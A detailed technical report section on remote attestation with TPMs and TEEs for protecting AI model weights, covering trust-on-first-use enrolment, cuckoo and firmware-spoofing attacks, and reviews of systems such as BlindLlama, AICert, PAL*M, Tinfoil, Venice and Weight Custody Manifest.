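At first contact, a server sends the verifier a TPM key and a set of measurements. "Trust on first use" can mean accepting either one unchecked, but a verifier can check one without checking the other. *Attestation in Trusted Computing* (Lee-Thorp, 2010) describes who certifies what under an older version of the TPM standards. One party, usually the manufacturer, certifies the TPM. A second certifies that the TPM is correctly built into its platform, and a third certifies the measurements that correctly working software should produce.

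The table shows what a verifier can conclude if a later quote passes its checks.

| | Independent reference values | First measurements accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Manufacturer certificate checked** | A genuine TPM holds measurements of software that someone other than the server has identified | A genuine TPM holds the same measurements as at enrolment, which may have been bad |
| **Key accepted unchecked** | Whoever holds the enrolled key reports the right measurements, which a program imitating a TPM could also do | Whoever holds the enrolled key reports the same measurements as at enrolment |

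The lower left cell is weaker than it looks, because reference values aren't secret and a supplier may well publish them. An attacker who enrols a software imitation of a TPM can look up the right value, sign 89 every time and run any kernel. Good reference values therefore add little until the verifier has checked the certificate. Credential activation doesn't prevent this attack, because it ties the attestation key to an endorsement key without showing that the endorsement key came from a manufacturer.

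Even in the top row, the certificate only shows that the key belongs to some TPM, which may be in a different machine. Parno's *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* calls the resulting problem a cuckoo attack. Malware on the user's computer passes the user's messages to the attacker's TPM, and the user mistakes it for the local one. Parno wrote out the user's reasoning as six logical rules and derived the contradiction that the same computer is both trusted and untrusted. He traced this to the rule that if a computer claims to contain a particular TPM, then it does. A verifier that enrols whatever key a server sends follows the same rule.

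Disconnecting the network during enrolment doesn't solve this, because an attacker with physical possession of a TPM can extract its private key and give it to the malware with the genuine certificate. The malware can then imitate the TPM offline. Parno also considered timing the replies, so that a distant TPM would answer too late. But TPMs then took half a second or more to sign, and the time varied a lot. Light could circle the Earth about four times during an average signature, so the extra delay from a distant TPM could be lost in that variation.

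### The procedure

SSH clients that trust on first use keep a local database of the keys they have accepted. *The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006) describes this method as one possible strategy. A key service can keep a similar database of TPM keys and measurements. Most of the steps below come from *What Attestation is*, which notes that administrators obtain some of their reference values by trust on first use.

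1. *Enrol.* The server sends its name, its endorsement key, its attestation key, a quote over a fresh nonce, and its event log. The key service checks the signature, replays the log, and makes sure that nobody has already registered that name. If it checks the endorsement certificate, it does so now.
2. *Store.* The key service saves the name, the keys, the PCR values, the event log and the TPM's reset count.
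3. *Compare.* When the server next asks for the weight key, the key service sends a new nonce and checks the new quote against the stored key and the stored values. If everything matches, it releases the weight key.
4. *Alarm.* If the values differ, the key service refuses the request, saves the new values as "proposed", and alerts an administrator.
5. *Re-enrol.* If the administrator confirms that the change was intended, the proposed values replace the stored ones, and the server tries again.

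The alarm has to block the request as well as notify someone. For example, according to IBM's *Host key checking*, when a host's key changes, the SSH client warns the user and disables password login so that the user can't give the password to an impostor.

Re-enrolment should also remove the old values. If the key service keeps accepting them, an attacker can boot an old kernel with a known vulnerability and still pass attestation. *What Attestation is* suggests deleting the old profile once the server has attested successfully with the new one.

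The owner also has to decide whether the key service may release the weight key straight after enrolment. If it does, a server that was already compromised gets the weights in its first exchange. The owner can instead enrol the server but withhold the key until someone has examined the stored log. This delays the server's use, but it gives the owner a chance to find a compromise before the server can decrypt the weights.

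### Three compromises of the example server

Suppose first that the attacker installs the altered kernel *before* enrolment. The register reads 53, and the key service stores 53 as the expected value. Every later boot gives 53 again, so every comparison succeeds and the altered kernel can read the plaintext weights each time. If an administrator reinstalls the approved kernel six months later, the register changes to 89 and the key service raises an alarm for the first time, in response to the repair. An administrator who doesn't know that the earlier kernel was altered might respond by restoring it from a backup.

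The stored event log lists the kernel's measurement as 15, so if the supplier later publishes 62 as the correct value, the owner can find the discrepancy without accessing the server. If the key service had saved only the final register value, the owner could tell that 53 was wrong, but not which component had caused it.

Now suppose the attacker arrives *after* enrolment. The key service has stored 89, and the server reboots into the altered kernel. The quote contains 53, so the comparison fails and the key service withholds the weight key. Trust on first use handles this case as well as an independent reference value would. Both miss the same attacks on the running engine's memory. And if the altered kernel gets the weight key some other way, such as from a copy on the disk, the failed comparison won't stop it.

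The third case is an attack *during an approved update*. The supplier releases a new kernel whose measurement is 68. With the same bootloader and weight loader, the register should end at 91. An attacker tampers with the update on its way to the server, and the kernel that arrives has a measurement of 22, which takes the register to 85. The two possible outcomes look like this to the key service:

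| | Kernel's measurement | Final register value | Result of comparison with 89 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine update | 68 | 91 | Alarm |
| Tampered update | 22 | 85 | Alarm |

The administrator expected an alarm because the update was scheduled. Google Cloud's *Shielded VM overview* advises customers to update the baseline if the failure is expected, and to stop the machine and investigate if it isn't. On the example server, an administrator who checked only whether the failure was expected would accept 85 as readily as 91. In the event log, only the kernel's entry changed, which rules out an attack on the bootloader, but both versions of the update change that entry.

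To tell them apart, the administrator needs to get the new kernel's hash from a source other than the server. If the supplier publishes the hash, 68, anyone can calculate 91 before installing the update and see that 85 is wrong. Without an independent source for the hash, the administrator is again relying on trust on first use.

### How the risk accumulates

Every re-enrolment without an independent value gives an attacker another opportunity. Suppose that each enrolment has a 1% chance of recording a compromised state, and that the enrolments are independent. The 1% is an invented figure, and the independence is an assumption. For *n* enrolments, each with probability *p* of recording a compromised state, the chance that at least one does so is:

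`1 - (1 - p)^n`

For 25 enrolments this is 1 - 0.99^25, or about 22%. The 25 enrolments could come from 25 servers enrolled once each, or from one server enrolled once and then updated monthly for two years. Ten servers updated this way would have 250 enrolments, and the chance of at least one bad record would be about 92%.

This result depends heavily on the servers' records being independent. If the owner installs all 25 servers from one image, and tampering with that image is the only danger, then either all the records are bad or none are. The chance of any bad record falls from 22% to 1%, although the average number of bad records stays at 0.25. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so a single image is safer, provided it is as hard to tamper with as each separate installation was. It probably won't be, because an attacker would gain much more by tampering with it. The owner should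 therefore check the shared image far more thoroughly than anyone could check 25 separate ones.

Checking before enrolment also helps, by lowering *p*. If an independent check caught nine out of ten compromised states, *p* would fall to 0.1%, and the figure for 25 enrolments would be about 2.5%.

### The case for it and the case against

Ylonen and Lonvick defend unchecked first connections on the grounds that security improves nothing if nobody uses it. When they wrote, the internet had no widely deployed system for certifying SSH keys, and the older alternative was telnet, which is much less secure. An unchecked SSH connection still protects against someone who only listens, but not against someone who impersonates the server. The working group concluded that the option weakened the protocol wherever people used it but made the internet as a whole more secure. Even so, Ylonen and Lonvick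 say that software should not normally allow unchecked connections by default.

Similarly, if a server's firmware has no published hashes, the owner may have to choose between trust on first use and not checking the firmware at all. Trust on first use requires only a little storage and catches later changes to anything the server measures. An attacker who arrives after enrolment has to avoid altering measured files or wait for an update. If the attacker had already altered the kernel before enrolment, they have to leave it unchanged, since even upgrading the malware could trigger the alarm.

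But the comparison with SSH makes attestation look better than it is. An attacker can defeat SSH's first-use check only by interfering with the network during the user's first connection, but can defeat a first-use measurement by altering the server at any time before enrolment, including in the factory, in the delivery van or in a storeroom. An SSH server can also keep the same key for years, whereas a server's measurements change with every kernel update. Red Hat warns that under the policy its instructions produce, any kernel or system update will make the machine fail attestation. If nearly every alarm follows a routine update, administrators will get used to approving the changes. In *Opportunistic Security*, an informational memo about internet security, Dukhovni (2014) describes web users who learned to ignore security warnings in much the same way.

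Recovery is also harder. A user who typed a password into a fake SSH server can change the password, but an owner who sent the weight key to a compromised server can't make the thief's copy of the weights useless. Dukhovni writes that trust on first use assumes the key from first contact "will be good enough to secure future communication". That assumption is reasonable for someone logging in to an unimportant machine. For an owner who expects well-funded attackers to target particular servers, it is more likely to be wrong, and the owner has much more to lose if it is. Such an owner can reasonably use trust on first use to detect changes, and as a stopgap for components with no better reference value, but it is a poor reason to release the weight key for the first time.

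### Improving the first record

A technician standing beside the server can establish which TPM is inside it. Parno suggests that manufacturers print a hash of the TPM's public key on the case, for the user to photograph or type into a trusted device. He considered a dedicated port wired to the TPM more secure, but thought manufacturers were unlikely to add one. Among the options he found plausible, he preferred typing because the trusted device can be simpler. *Device Enrollment* (2021), a companion to *What Attestation is*, describes scanning the endorsement key from a QR code on the shipment manifest, so that the owner can enrol a device without contacting it. An attacker who substituted another TPM would then have to change the manifest too.

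The same technician can make the first measurement more trustworthy by keeping the server off the network, installing the approved image from a disk whose hash someone has checked, and recording the first boot before anyone else gets access. This excludes remote attackers, but the server could still have been compromised at the factory. Parno cites news reports of new iPods and digital photo frames that had viruses on them.

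Certificate checks are cheaper and need nobody on site. They move a server from the bottom row of the two-by-two table to the top row. If the manufacturer also issues a device identity certificate, Keylime can use it to tie the attestation key to the machine's serial number, which the owner can compare with the delivery records. A vTPM needs a different check because the cloud provider creates it. Google Cloud, to use the example in Keylime's documentation, lets customers look up the endorsement key of a particular virtual machine. The documentation warns that without such a check, an attacker could substitute quotes from a malicious vTPM. Parno points out that a third party must find out where a TPM is before certifying its location, so someone still has to locate it physically. None of these certificates makes the first measurement more trustworthy.

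#### Several observers

Another approach is to ask others which key they have seen. *Perspectives*, by Wendlandt, Andersen and Perrig, does this for SSH servers and for websites with self-signed certificates. Computers called notaries regularly connect to these services from different parts of the internet and record which key each service used and when. A client that receives an unfamiliar key asks several notaries for their records. A key has *quorum* if at least *q* of the *n* notaries report it, and its *quorum duration* is how long it has had quorum without a break.

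Clients can choose their own thresholds for accepting a key. In slides for *Perspectives*, Wendlandt gives a strict example that requires every notary to have seen the key consistently for the past three days, and a lenient one that requires at least half to see it now. The strict rule will reject legitimate servers that are new or have just changed their keys.

An attacker on the client's local network can defeat ordinary trust on first use, but notaries elsewhere still receive the real key. An attacker on the server's network link can send every notary a false key, and the client is then safe only if it requires a quorum duration longer than the attack. A notary can also be dishonest, so the design has other notaries keep copies of its records, which the notary can't later change. If a client requires four notaries to agree and two copies to confirm each of them, an attacker who controls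 the client's network link must control four notaries to make a false key look current, but twelve (4 + 4 × 2) to make it look old. The version that Wendlandt and colleagues released did not include the copies, partly because one trusted organization ran all its notaries.

Notaries that watched the example server would help verify its TPM key, since a network attacker would have to deceive all of them. They would help very little with its measurements, because if the altered kernel was there from the start, the server would report 53 to every notary every day, and the bad value would build up a long, consistent history. Comparing measurements from different servers works better. If nine organizations run the same kernel and record 62, a tenth that records 15 has a reason to investigate. The comparison fails if the attacker reached the supplier and gave all ten the same bad kernel. It is also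 slow to help with urgent updates, because a new kernel has no history.

#### Reproducible builds and the layers below them

If a component has a reproducible build, the owner can calculate its expected measurement before the server arrives, instead of trusting the measurement from first use. On the example server, this could cover the kernel, the weight loader and the inference engine. Motherboard firmware is harder, because most of it is closed-source and suppliers rarely publish its hashes. A realistic policy might therefore use calculated values for the upper layers and first-use values for the firmware.

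Such a policy depends on the firmware record being trustworthy. If an attacker replaced most of the firmware before enrolment, the small first block would measure the replacement correctly, and the key service would store its hash as normal. The malicious firmware could then start an altered bootloader but send the TPM 31, the measurement of the approved one. The altered bootloader could report 62 for an altered kernel, and so on up the chain. The reported measurements would all match the calculated values, even though none of those values described the software that was running. Trusting the first measurement of the firmware therefore puts every later entry in doubt, whereas trusting the first measurement of an inference engine affects only the engine. An owner who can independently verify only a few components should start with the lowest ones in the chain.

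#### Transparency logs

A transparency log is a public record that people can add to, but nobody can remove or change its entries without detection. In a deployment shown in Trzupek's slides, a confidential virtual machine submits its quote to Rekor, a public log run by the Sigstore project, before a key broker releases the model key. The entry preserves what the machine reported, but it doesn't establish that the measured code is trustworthy.

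The log becomes useful when someone later obtains an independent value. A researcher who compiles the example server's kernel six months after enrolment, and gets 62, could search the log for servers that reported a different value for the same version. This requires owners to publish the individual measurements and the software versions they belong to, since a final register value is hard to interpret alone. An owner who doesn't want to reveal these details can keep the enrolment logs private, but an intruder who gains access to them might edit them. In either case, the discovery may come after the weights have been stolen, and the owner learns only which servers to stop supplying with keys.

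## What systems built to attest model-serving code have demonstrated

Several companies and research groups have built systems that attest model-serving code, but few set out to protect weights. Their users mostly want to know that nobody reads their prompts, or that the model answering them is the one they asked for, and many of the models are free to download anyway. Such a system can include a hash of the weights in its evidence without keeping the weights secret. The hash identifies the weights, but preventing copying also requires encryption, key release and isolated memory.

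### Mithril Security's TPM designs

Mithril Security's BlindLlama is the closest of these systems to the example server. It ran open-weight language models on rented cloud machines and gave users evidence meant to show that the company's administrators couldn't read their prompts. According to Mithril Security's *Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs)*, a vTPM records the firmware, bootloader and system files as the machine boots. BlindLlama then extends additional PCRs with hashes of the inference server's code, the model weights and the server's TLS certificate.

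The user's client program acts as the verifier, checking a quote of these registers before it sends a prompt. The cloud provider's certificates are supposed to authenticate the attestation key. The client has fixed reference values for firmware and other parts that never change, and it replays an event log for the application. Mithril Security's launch post, *Introducing BlindLlama, Zero-Trust AI APIs With Privacy Guarantees & Traceability*, says the client also checks the server's code against the latest version on GitHub. The expected value for the code therefore comes from public source code, not from the running server.

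The certificate check didn't work. Mithril Security warns in its documentation that Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, had not signed an endorsement for the attestation key, and the client in its *quick tour* prints the same warning for alpha version 0.1. According to the launch post, however, the cloud provider did endorse the TPM's signature. The documentation is more credible on this point, since a company has little reason to invent a flaw in its own product. Without the endorsement, a client can't tell whether a quote comes from a real vTPM.

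Mithril Security also doesn't specify which program measures the inference server's code. It says only that "the BlindLlama server" records the hash. If the inference server measured itself, the recorded hash is poor evidence of what code it was running.

Mithril Security then built a second version, BlindLlama-v2, with a grant from OpenAI's cybersecurity programme. Its *Quick tour for BlindLlama-v2 OpenAI* (2023), which labels the software a prototype, shows how to serve Llama 2 7B or GPT-2 on an Azure machine with a vTPM and an NVIDIA A100 GPU. BlindLlama-v2 measures whole disk images, so it doesn't rely on any program to attest to its own integrity. PCR 4 covers the kernel and the files it starts with. A separate application disk holds the containers, the network policy and the weights, and a single root hash for that disk goes into PCR 15. The developer generates the expected values while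 building the disks and gives them to the client.

Two more registers, which would record kernel options and system extensions, must stay at zero, so nobody can weaken the system by adding an option at boot. The production image has no shell and no SSH access, so an administrator can't log in and attach a debugger to the inference engine, which was one of the gaps in the example server.

The image also blocks most outgoing connections, but its firewall rules allow DNS queries, the lookups that turn website names into addresses. A malicious program can hide data in these queries, although Mithril Security describes the setup as letting out only the model's answers. Anyone who reads the rules can find this gap, and a valid quote confirms that the machine loaded those rules.

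BlindLlama-v2 does little to keep weights secret. Its published workflow uploads the application disk to Azure without an encryption step, and no key service checks a quote before releasing a decryption key. The root hash detects changes to the disk but doesn't hide its contents. The A100 also lacks the protected mode that NVIDIA introduced with its next generation of GPUs, and the vTPM depends on the hypervisor, so whoever controls the hypervisor could read the weights in memory. That may be acceptable to a user worried about Mithril Security's administrators, but an owner of secret weights would have to trust Microsoft completely.

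#### AICert and where a model came from

The company's other TPM project, AICert, attests training. According to Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview*, AICert starts a cloud machine from a fixed image and records its server certificate in PCR 15. It then records the training inputs in PCR 14, fine-tunes the model (trains an existing model further on new data), records the outputs in PCR 8 and requests a quote. The training containers are part of the fixed image and have no network access during training.

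AICert checks the boot measurements against known values, but it has no such values in advance for a customer's data or the resulting weights. Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* tells users to check PCRs 8, 14 and 15 themselves. Some of the hashes they compare are SHA-1, for which researchers have constructed pairs of different files with the same hash. Someone could exploit this by preparing two versions of a dataset with the same hash.

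The TPM doesn't establish that the inputs produced the outputs. If the server hashed the training data, ignored it and then hashed an unrelated model, the quote would look equally valid. The link between PCR 14 and PCR 8 depends on the server program doing what its source code appears to do.

AICert can't prove that a model "was not trained on copyrighted, biased or non-consensual" personal data, although Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023) advertises such proof. Mithril Security's *AICert v1.0* presents the software as a proof of concept for fine-tuning only, so the customer starts from a base model that someone else trained. The hash in PCR 14 identifies that base model but not its training data. Mithril Security also acknowledges that AICert doesn't inspect data or code for hidden problems. AICert isn't meant to protect weights, since it sends the finished model to the customer who ordered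 it.

Neither AICert nor the original BlindLlama appears to be actively maintained, though the evidence is from 2025. When a repository index checked AICert's code in May 2025, the last recorded change was from 25 June 2024. RAND was still repeating AICert's own warning against production use in August 2025. The last recorded change to Mithril Security's *blind_llama_client*, the original client, was in July 2024, also as of May 2025, although the company had not marked it as archived. BlindLlama-v2 had changed more recently, on 20 March 2025, less than two weeks before the index last checked it.

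### Evidence that identifies the weights

Newer systems mostly use a TEE instead of a TPM.

*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses a TEE and no TPM to attest individual operations on a language model. With it, a company could prove to a regulator that it fine-tuned a certain model on a certain dataset, or that a model with a certain hash gave a certain answer. The framework runs in a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX, with an NVIDIA H100 GPU in its protected mode. It hashes the operation's inputs and outputs and puts the hashes in a data field of the processor's report. An Intel enclave then signs a quote covering this field and the virtual machine's measurement. For work done on a GPU, the framework adds the GPU's own attestation token.

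Large datasets make the hashing difficult. They often stay on a disk that the untrusted host controls, and training software reads the records in random order. An ordinary hash chain, like the one in a PCR, would give a different answer for every order. PAL\*M therefore uses a *multiset hash*, which multiplies the records' hashes together:

`MSH(M) = product over all records b of h(b)^(number of times b occurs)`

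A toy version multiplies the records' hashes and takes the remainder after dividing by 97. Suppose record A at position 1 hashes to 5, B at position 2 to 12, and C at position 3 to 31. Their product is 1,860, and the remainder is 17 in whatever order the software reads them. Each hash includes the record's position, which exposes a host that rearranges the records. If the host swaps A and B, the software hashes B at position 1 and A at position 2. If these hash to 9 and 40, the remainder becomes 5 instead of 17. The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime in place of 97. The method works only if the software reads every record exactly once.

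Chantasantitam and colleagues measured how much time this adds compared with doing the same work in a TDX virtual machine without their framework. In the table, GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, and the other rows use Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion. The training and evaluation rows use datasets that stay on disk.

| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Extra time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
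| Training GPT-2 | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
| Evaluation on MMLU, a question-answering test | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 12.6% |
| Chat session of 50 prompts | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 12.8% |
| Single inference | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |

The paper's own percentages are lower because Chantasantitam and colleagues divide the extra time by a total that includes it. This gives an overhead of 66% for the single inference and 11.4% for the chat session, slightly above the "<11%" in their abstract. Hashing takes about 27 seconds, which is most of the extra time for a single inference. A 50-prompt chat session needs only about a second more of hashing, so its overhead is modest.

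Verifying the evidence requires reference values, which the protocol obtains from Intel and NVIDIA for the platform and from a trusted authority for the models and datasets. Intel can vouch for its TDX software, but someone else has to supply and justify the measurement of the virtual machine image that contains the framework's hashing code. Chantasantitam and colleagues also used Tamarin to prove that an attacker who controls the host and the network can't produce false evidence that passes verification. The proof treats the GPU and the virtual machine as a single trusted unit and does not cover swapping one GPU for another. Their threat model excludes physical attacks and side channels, which leak secrets through effects such as timing.

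Chantasantitam and colleagues distinguish their system, which aims at integrity, from earlier ones that keep models confidential. The evidence contains a hash of the model, so a regulator can verify it without receiving the weights. But the host saves the model to disk before the protected virtual machine reads it, and the protocol doesn't require the file to be encrypted. This makes sense when the company running the host also owns the model, but it wouldn't protect an owner who placed weights on someone else's server.

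#### A commercial service

Tinfoil offers the public an attested inference service and publishes most of what a user needs to check it. An AMD or Intel processor signs the evidence, and the company's account of the process includes no TPM. The processor measures the virtual machine's firmware and kernel, but it can't measure the weights, because the machine loads them later. Tinfoil connects the weights to the signed evidence through a configuration file:

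1. The kernel's command line contains a hash of the configuration file, and the processor's measurements cover it.
2. During boot, the virtual machine checks the file on disk against that hash.
3. The file lists the root hash of the disk that holds the weights.
4. The kernel checks every block it reads from that disk against the root hash.

An attacker who alters the weights therefore has to change the root hash in the file too. That changes the file's own hash, so the boot check fails. Changing the command line as well would alter the signed measurement, so the user's client would reject the server.

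The expected measurements come from a build that others can repeat. An automated process on GitHub builds the image, calculates the measurements and submits them to Sigstore's public log, and the client compares them with the ones the processor signed. The virtual machine verifies each GPU during boot and doesn't start if the check fails, so a client that trusts the measured boot code can rely on it to have checked the GPUs.

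Tinfoil's users normally connect through a router that runs in its own TEE and checks the servers behind it. The router accepts the latest release from the model's public repository, so someone who controlled the repository could publish a malicious release that would pass attestation, though the log would preserve evidence of the change. The router also sends billing records to an ordinary server outside the TEE. Tinfoil says these records contain no prompts or answers, and it points users to the source code that creates them, since the measurement alone can't confirm this.

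Tinfoil's attestation shows users that the server loaded a particular set of weights, which matters if they suspect a provider of substituting a cheaper model. It doesn't keep the weights secret, and for Tinfoil's purposes it doesn't need to, since the company's tool builds the weight disks from files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

#### The Venice audit

Venice, an AI service that offers encrypted inference, shows how much an attested service can leave out. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* reports Bednar's 2026 audit of the service. Bednar also wrote a client program for Venice, so he knows the system well but isn't a complete outsider.

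Prompts travel encrypted to a gateway inside a TDX virtual machine run by another company, Phala. The gateway decrypts them and forwards them to an attested router, which passes them to a GPU server. Bednar verified the chain as far as the router. He found that the measured claims did not cover the serving software or the model weights, so a user could not check which program or model received a prompt.

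The measured parts had gaps too:

- The gateway builds its code when it boots, using stored files that survive from one boot to the next. The measurement doesn't pin the exact program that results.
- The operator may be able to add an SSH key that gives full control of the gateway, and the attestation doesn't reveal whether anyone has.
- The settings allow public logs and detailed error messages, which could expose parts of failed requests.
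- The gateway checks the next machine's attestation and records the result, but on Venice's route it doesn't refuse to continue if the check fails.

Bednar still considers the service better than an ordinary promise not to keep logs, and he is probably right, since the gateway did run in a TEE and the user's encryption key did come from inside it. He cites an independent report on Venice that reached the same overall conclusion. The report comes from a project by Andrew Miller, who tests about twenty such providers every day and compares what their attestations prove with what they advertise.

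Venice's attestation covers the gateway, which handles prompts, but not the software on the GPU server, which handles the plaintext weights. A weight owner would need attestation of the GPU server's software instead.

### Making access to the weights depend on the evidence

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) lets an auditor test a model in a TEE without seeing the weights or showing the test questions to the model's owner. When the TEE starts, it creates an encryption key pair and includes the public key in its attestation. The model's owner checks the attestation, encrypts the weights to that key and sends them. The auditor does the same with the test code and questions. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed result that includes hashes of the model and the audit.

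The owner withholds the weights until the code that will handle them has passed attestation. The owner does the checking and encrypts the weights separately for each TEE, so no separate key service is needed. The reference values come from a published image and build scripts, so the owner can check them by rebuilding the image. In a later stage, the TEE serves the audited model to users, and it won't start if the model's hash doesn't match the one in the audit record.

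The prototype used AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE for virtual machines. The enclave's measurements are called PCRs, as a TPM's are, but Amazon's attestation system signs them, so everyone involved has to trust Amazon. The enclaves had limited memory and no GPU, so the prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on a CPU. Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, summarization and resistance to toxic requests.

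The enclave was very slow, producing 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues give the cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but in their detailed results that figure is for an ordinary CPU without an enclave. They expect a version with a protected GPU to cost about five times as much as ordinary GPU inference, but they haven't built one.

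Compressing the model also weakens the audit. The TEE can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that both behave alike. In tests by Schnabl and colleagues, the compressed model answered 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full model. Part of the difference may come from the compressed version's shorter context. The researchers argue that auditing the compressed model is still a valid approximation of auditing the full one.

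The prototype is a limited test of weight protection. Llama's weights are public, so nobody had a reason to steal them, and the published protocols leave out details a real deployment would need, such as replay prevention. Schnabl and colleagues also acknowledge that users might be able to reconstruct parts of a model by querying it. But the prototype does show the full sequence of attesting the code, encrypting the weights for it, and running them there.

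#### Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026 for model developers whose customers want to run secret weights on their own machines. The customer controls the server and might try to steal the weights.

The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, describes a design in which a manifest identifies the weights and lists the measurements of approved serving software. The model's developer and the custodian, who runs the key service, both sign the manifest. The key service checks evidence from the server's TEE, and from its GPU if the policy requires one. To prevent relay attacks, it encrypts the weight key to a public key that the evidence covers.

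The key service must be set up in advance to trust a particular manifest. Otherwise an attacker could write a manifest that approves malicious software, sign it with their own keys and submit it with the request, and all the signatures would be valid.

The server must also renew its permission regularly, or the software has to stop serving and erase the key. This lets the developer withdraw access from an honest customer, but it depends on the same software that already has the plaintext weights. If an attacker has taken over that software, it may keep a copy. Siddique warns that the example code changing its own status to "expired" doesn't prove the key is gone from memory. He also points out that if approved software has a function for exporting weights, attestation won't remove it.

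The public evidence for the design consists of software tests. In the basic demonstration, the key service released a placeholder key for an approved measurement and refused when the measurement changed. A larger suite of 91 checks also passed, divided into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10 checks according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. All of the checks use synthetic evidence, which software generates with invented certificates instead of a chip manufacturer's, and none verifies a GPU's signatures. The results show that the program makes the right decision when given suitable inputs, but they can't establish that a real server would keep the weights from its owner.

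OPAQUE reports that it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud. No outside group appears to have publicly confirmed these runs. The company says two independent builds of its software gave identical output across 5,948 files, which makes it easier to check that the software matches its source but doesn't verify the hardware. Help Net Security notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether an attacker has extracted the signing key from the chip.

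Even a flawless implementation would not fully meet RAND's SL4, because the key service holds the weight key outside the TEE. But it would give a server the key only after the server's software passed attestation, something BlindLlama, AICert and Tinfoil never attempted.

### What frontier developers have reported

A preliminary search, which did not systematically cover each company's publications, found no frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) that reports using TPM attestation for its own weight-handling code. The lack of a public report is weak evidence about what developers do, because they also have good reasons to keep the details of their defences private.

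The closest public statements concern TEEs. Chantasantitam and colleagues write that AI companies are "exploring" confidential virtual machines, citing the white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic and a 2024 post by OpenAI. That falls far short of saying that the companies run every production server this way. OpenAI gave Mithril Security a grant for work on TPM attestation for GPU servers, but the grant isn't evidence that OpenAI attests its own servers.

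The fifth column of the table matters most for theft. Only two of the designs make access to the weights depend on attestation, and neither uses a TPM.

| System | What it measures | What signs the evidence | Source of reference values | Weights or key withheld until attestation passes? | What has been tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BlindLlama | Boot software, server code, weights, TLS certificate | Cloud vTPM, with a key Azure had not endorsed | Fixed values and published code | No | Alpha release |
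| BlindLlama-v2 | Operating system image and a disk that includes the weights | Azure vTPM | The developer's disk build | No | Prototype with small public models |
| AICert | Boot software, server certificate, fine-tuning inputs and outputs | Azure vTPM | The image build; users check inputs and outputs | No | Proof of concept |
| PAL\*M | Virtual machine image, GPU, operation, inputs and outputs | Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPU; no TPM | Intel, NVIDIA and a trusted authority | No | Overheads on an H100; Tamarin proof |
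| Attestable Audits | Enclave image, model, audit code and data | AWS Nitro; no TPM | Published image that others can rebuild | Yes, the owner sends encrypted weights | Three benchmarks with a public model on a CPU |
| Tinfoil | Firmware, kernel and configuration; the configuration pins the weights | AMD or Intel processor; no TPM named | Reproducible builds and a public log | No, the weights are public | Commercial service that users can check |
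| Venice | Parts of the gateway and router, but not the serving software or weights | Intel TDX on the gateway | Published code, though the gateway builds its program at boot | No | Audit by Bednar |
| Weight Custody Manifest | Serving software, and a GPU if required | TEE on the CPU, and the GPU if required; no TPM named | List signed by the developer and custodian | Yes, the key service holds the key | 91 checks on synthetic evidence; hardware runs reported by OPAQUE |

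## What running attestation on many servers has shown

The developers of BlindLlama-v2 and Tinfoil build fixed images, so they can calculate the expected measurements before any server starts. An operator with hundreds of mixed servers can rarely do this, because other companies supply much of the software that the servers measure, and different servers run different versions of it. Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server*, a blog article from April 2026, describes the problems this causes. Its author has deployed measured boot at scale more than once and worked on firmware transparency at Google. The article contains no data from a named fleet, so its claims about what operators do rest on one practitioner's experience, except where a specification or a supplier's documentation supports them.

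### Why expected values are hard to obtain

According to the article, nobody has ever published a database of known-good TPM measurements. To show why, it counts the possible states of an imaginary fleet. Servers of one hardware model run 3 firmware versions, 2 bootloaders, 4 kernels and 3 versions of the initial RAM disk, a small temporary file system that the kernel uses while it starts. If any version can occur with any other, the number of combinations is:

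`3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72`

Five hardware models with 72 combinations each give 360 combinations. Each produces its own set of register values, and kernel command-line options multiply the number again.

The arithmetic is right, but it overstates the work, because a TPM has several registers. Firmware normally goes into PCR 0 and the bootloader into PCR 4, while the kernel and RAM disk go into higher-numbered registers. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) explains that this separation exists so that updating one class of software doesn't change the other registers. A verifier can therefore keep a separate list for each register.

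Suppose the kernel and RAM disk share a register, and all five models use the same bootloaders, kernels and RAM disks. The owner needs 5 × 3 = 15 values for firmware, 2 for bootloaders and 4 × 3 = 12 for the shared register, which makes 29. An owner who checks individual event-log entries needs only 15 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 24 hashes. The difference grows when a supplier releases a fifth kernel:

| What the owner lists | Entries with 4 kernels | Entries with 5 kernels |
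| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole-server combinations | 360 | 450 |
| Values for each register | 29 | 32 |
| Individual event-log hashes | 24 | 25 |

All three lists accept the same servers. An owner needs the long list only to refuse particular combinations, such as a new kernel with an old bootloader.

The short lists work only if identical software always produces identical values. According to Intel's documentation for an older attestation product, PCR 0 depends only on the firmware version and is the same on every host with that version. But Unmitigated Risk lists processor microcode and some firmware settings among the things that affect PCR 0.

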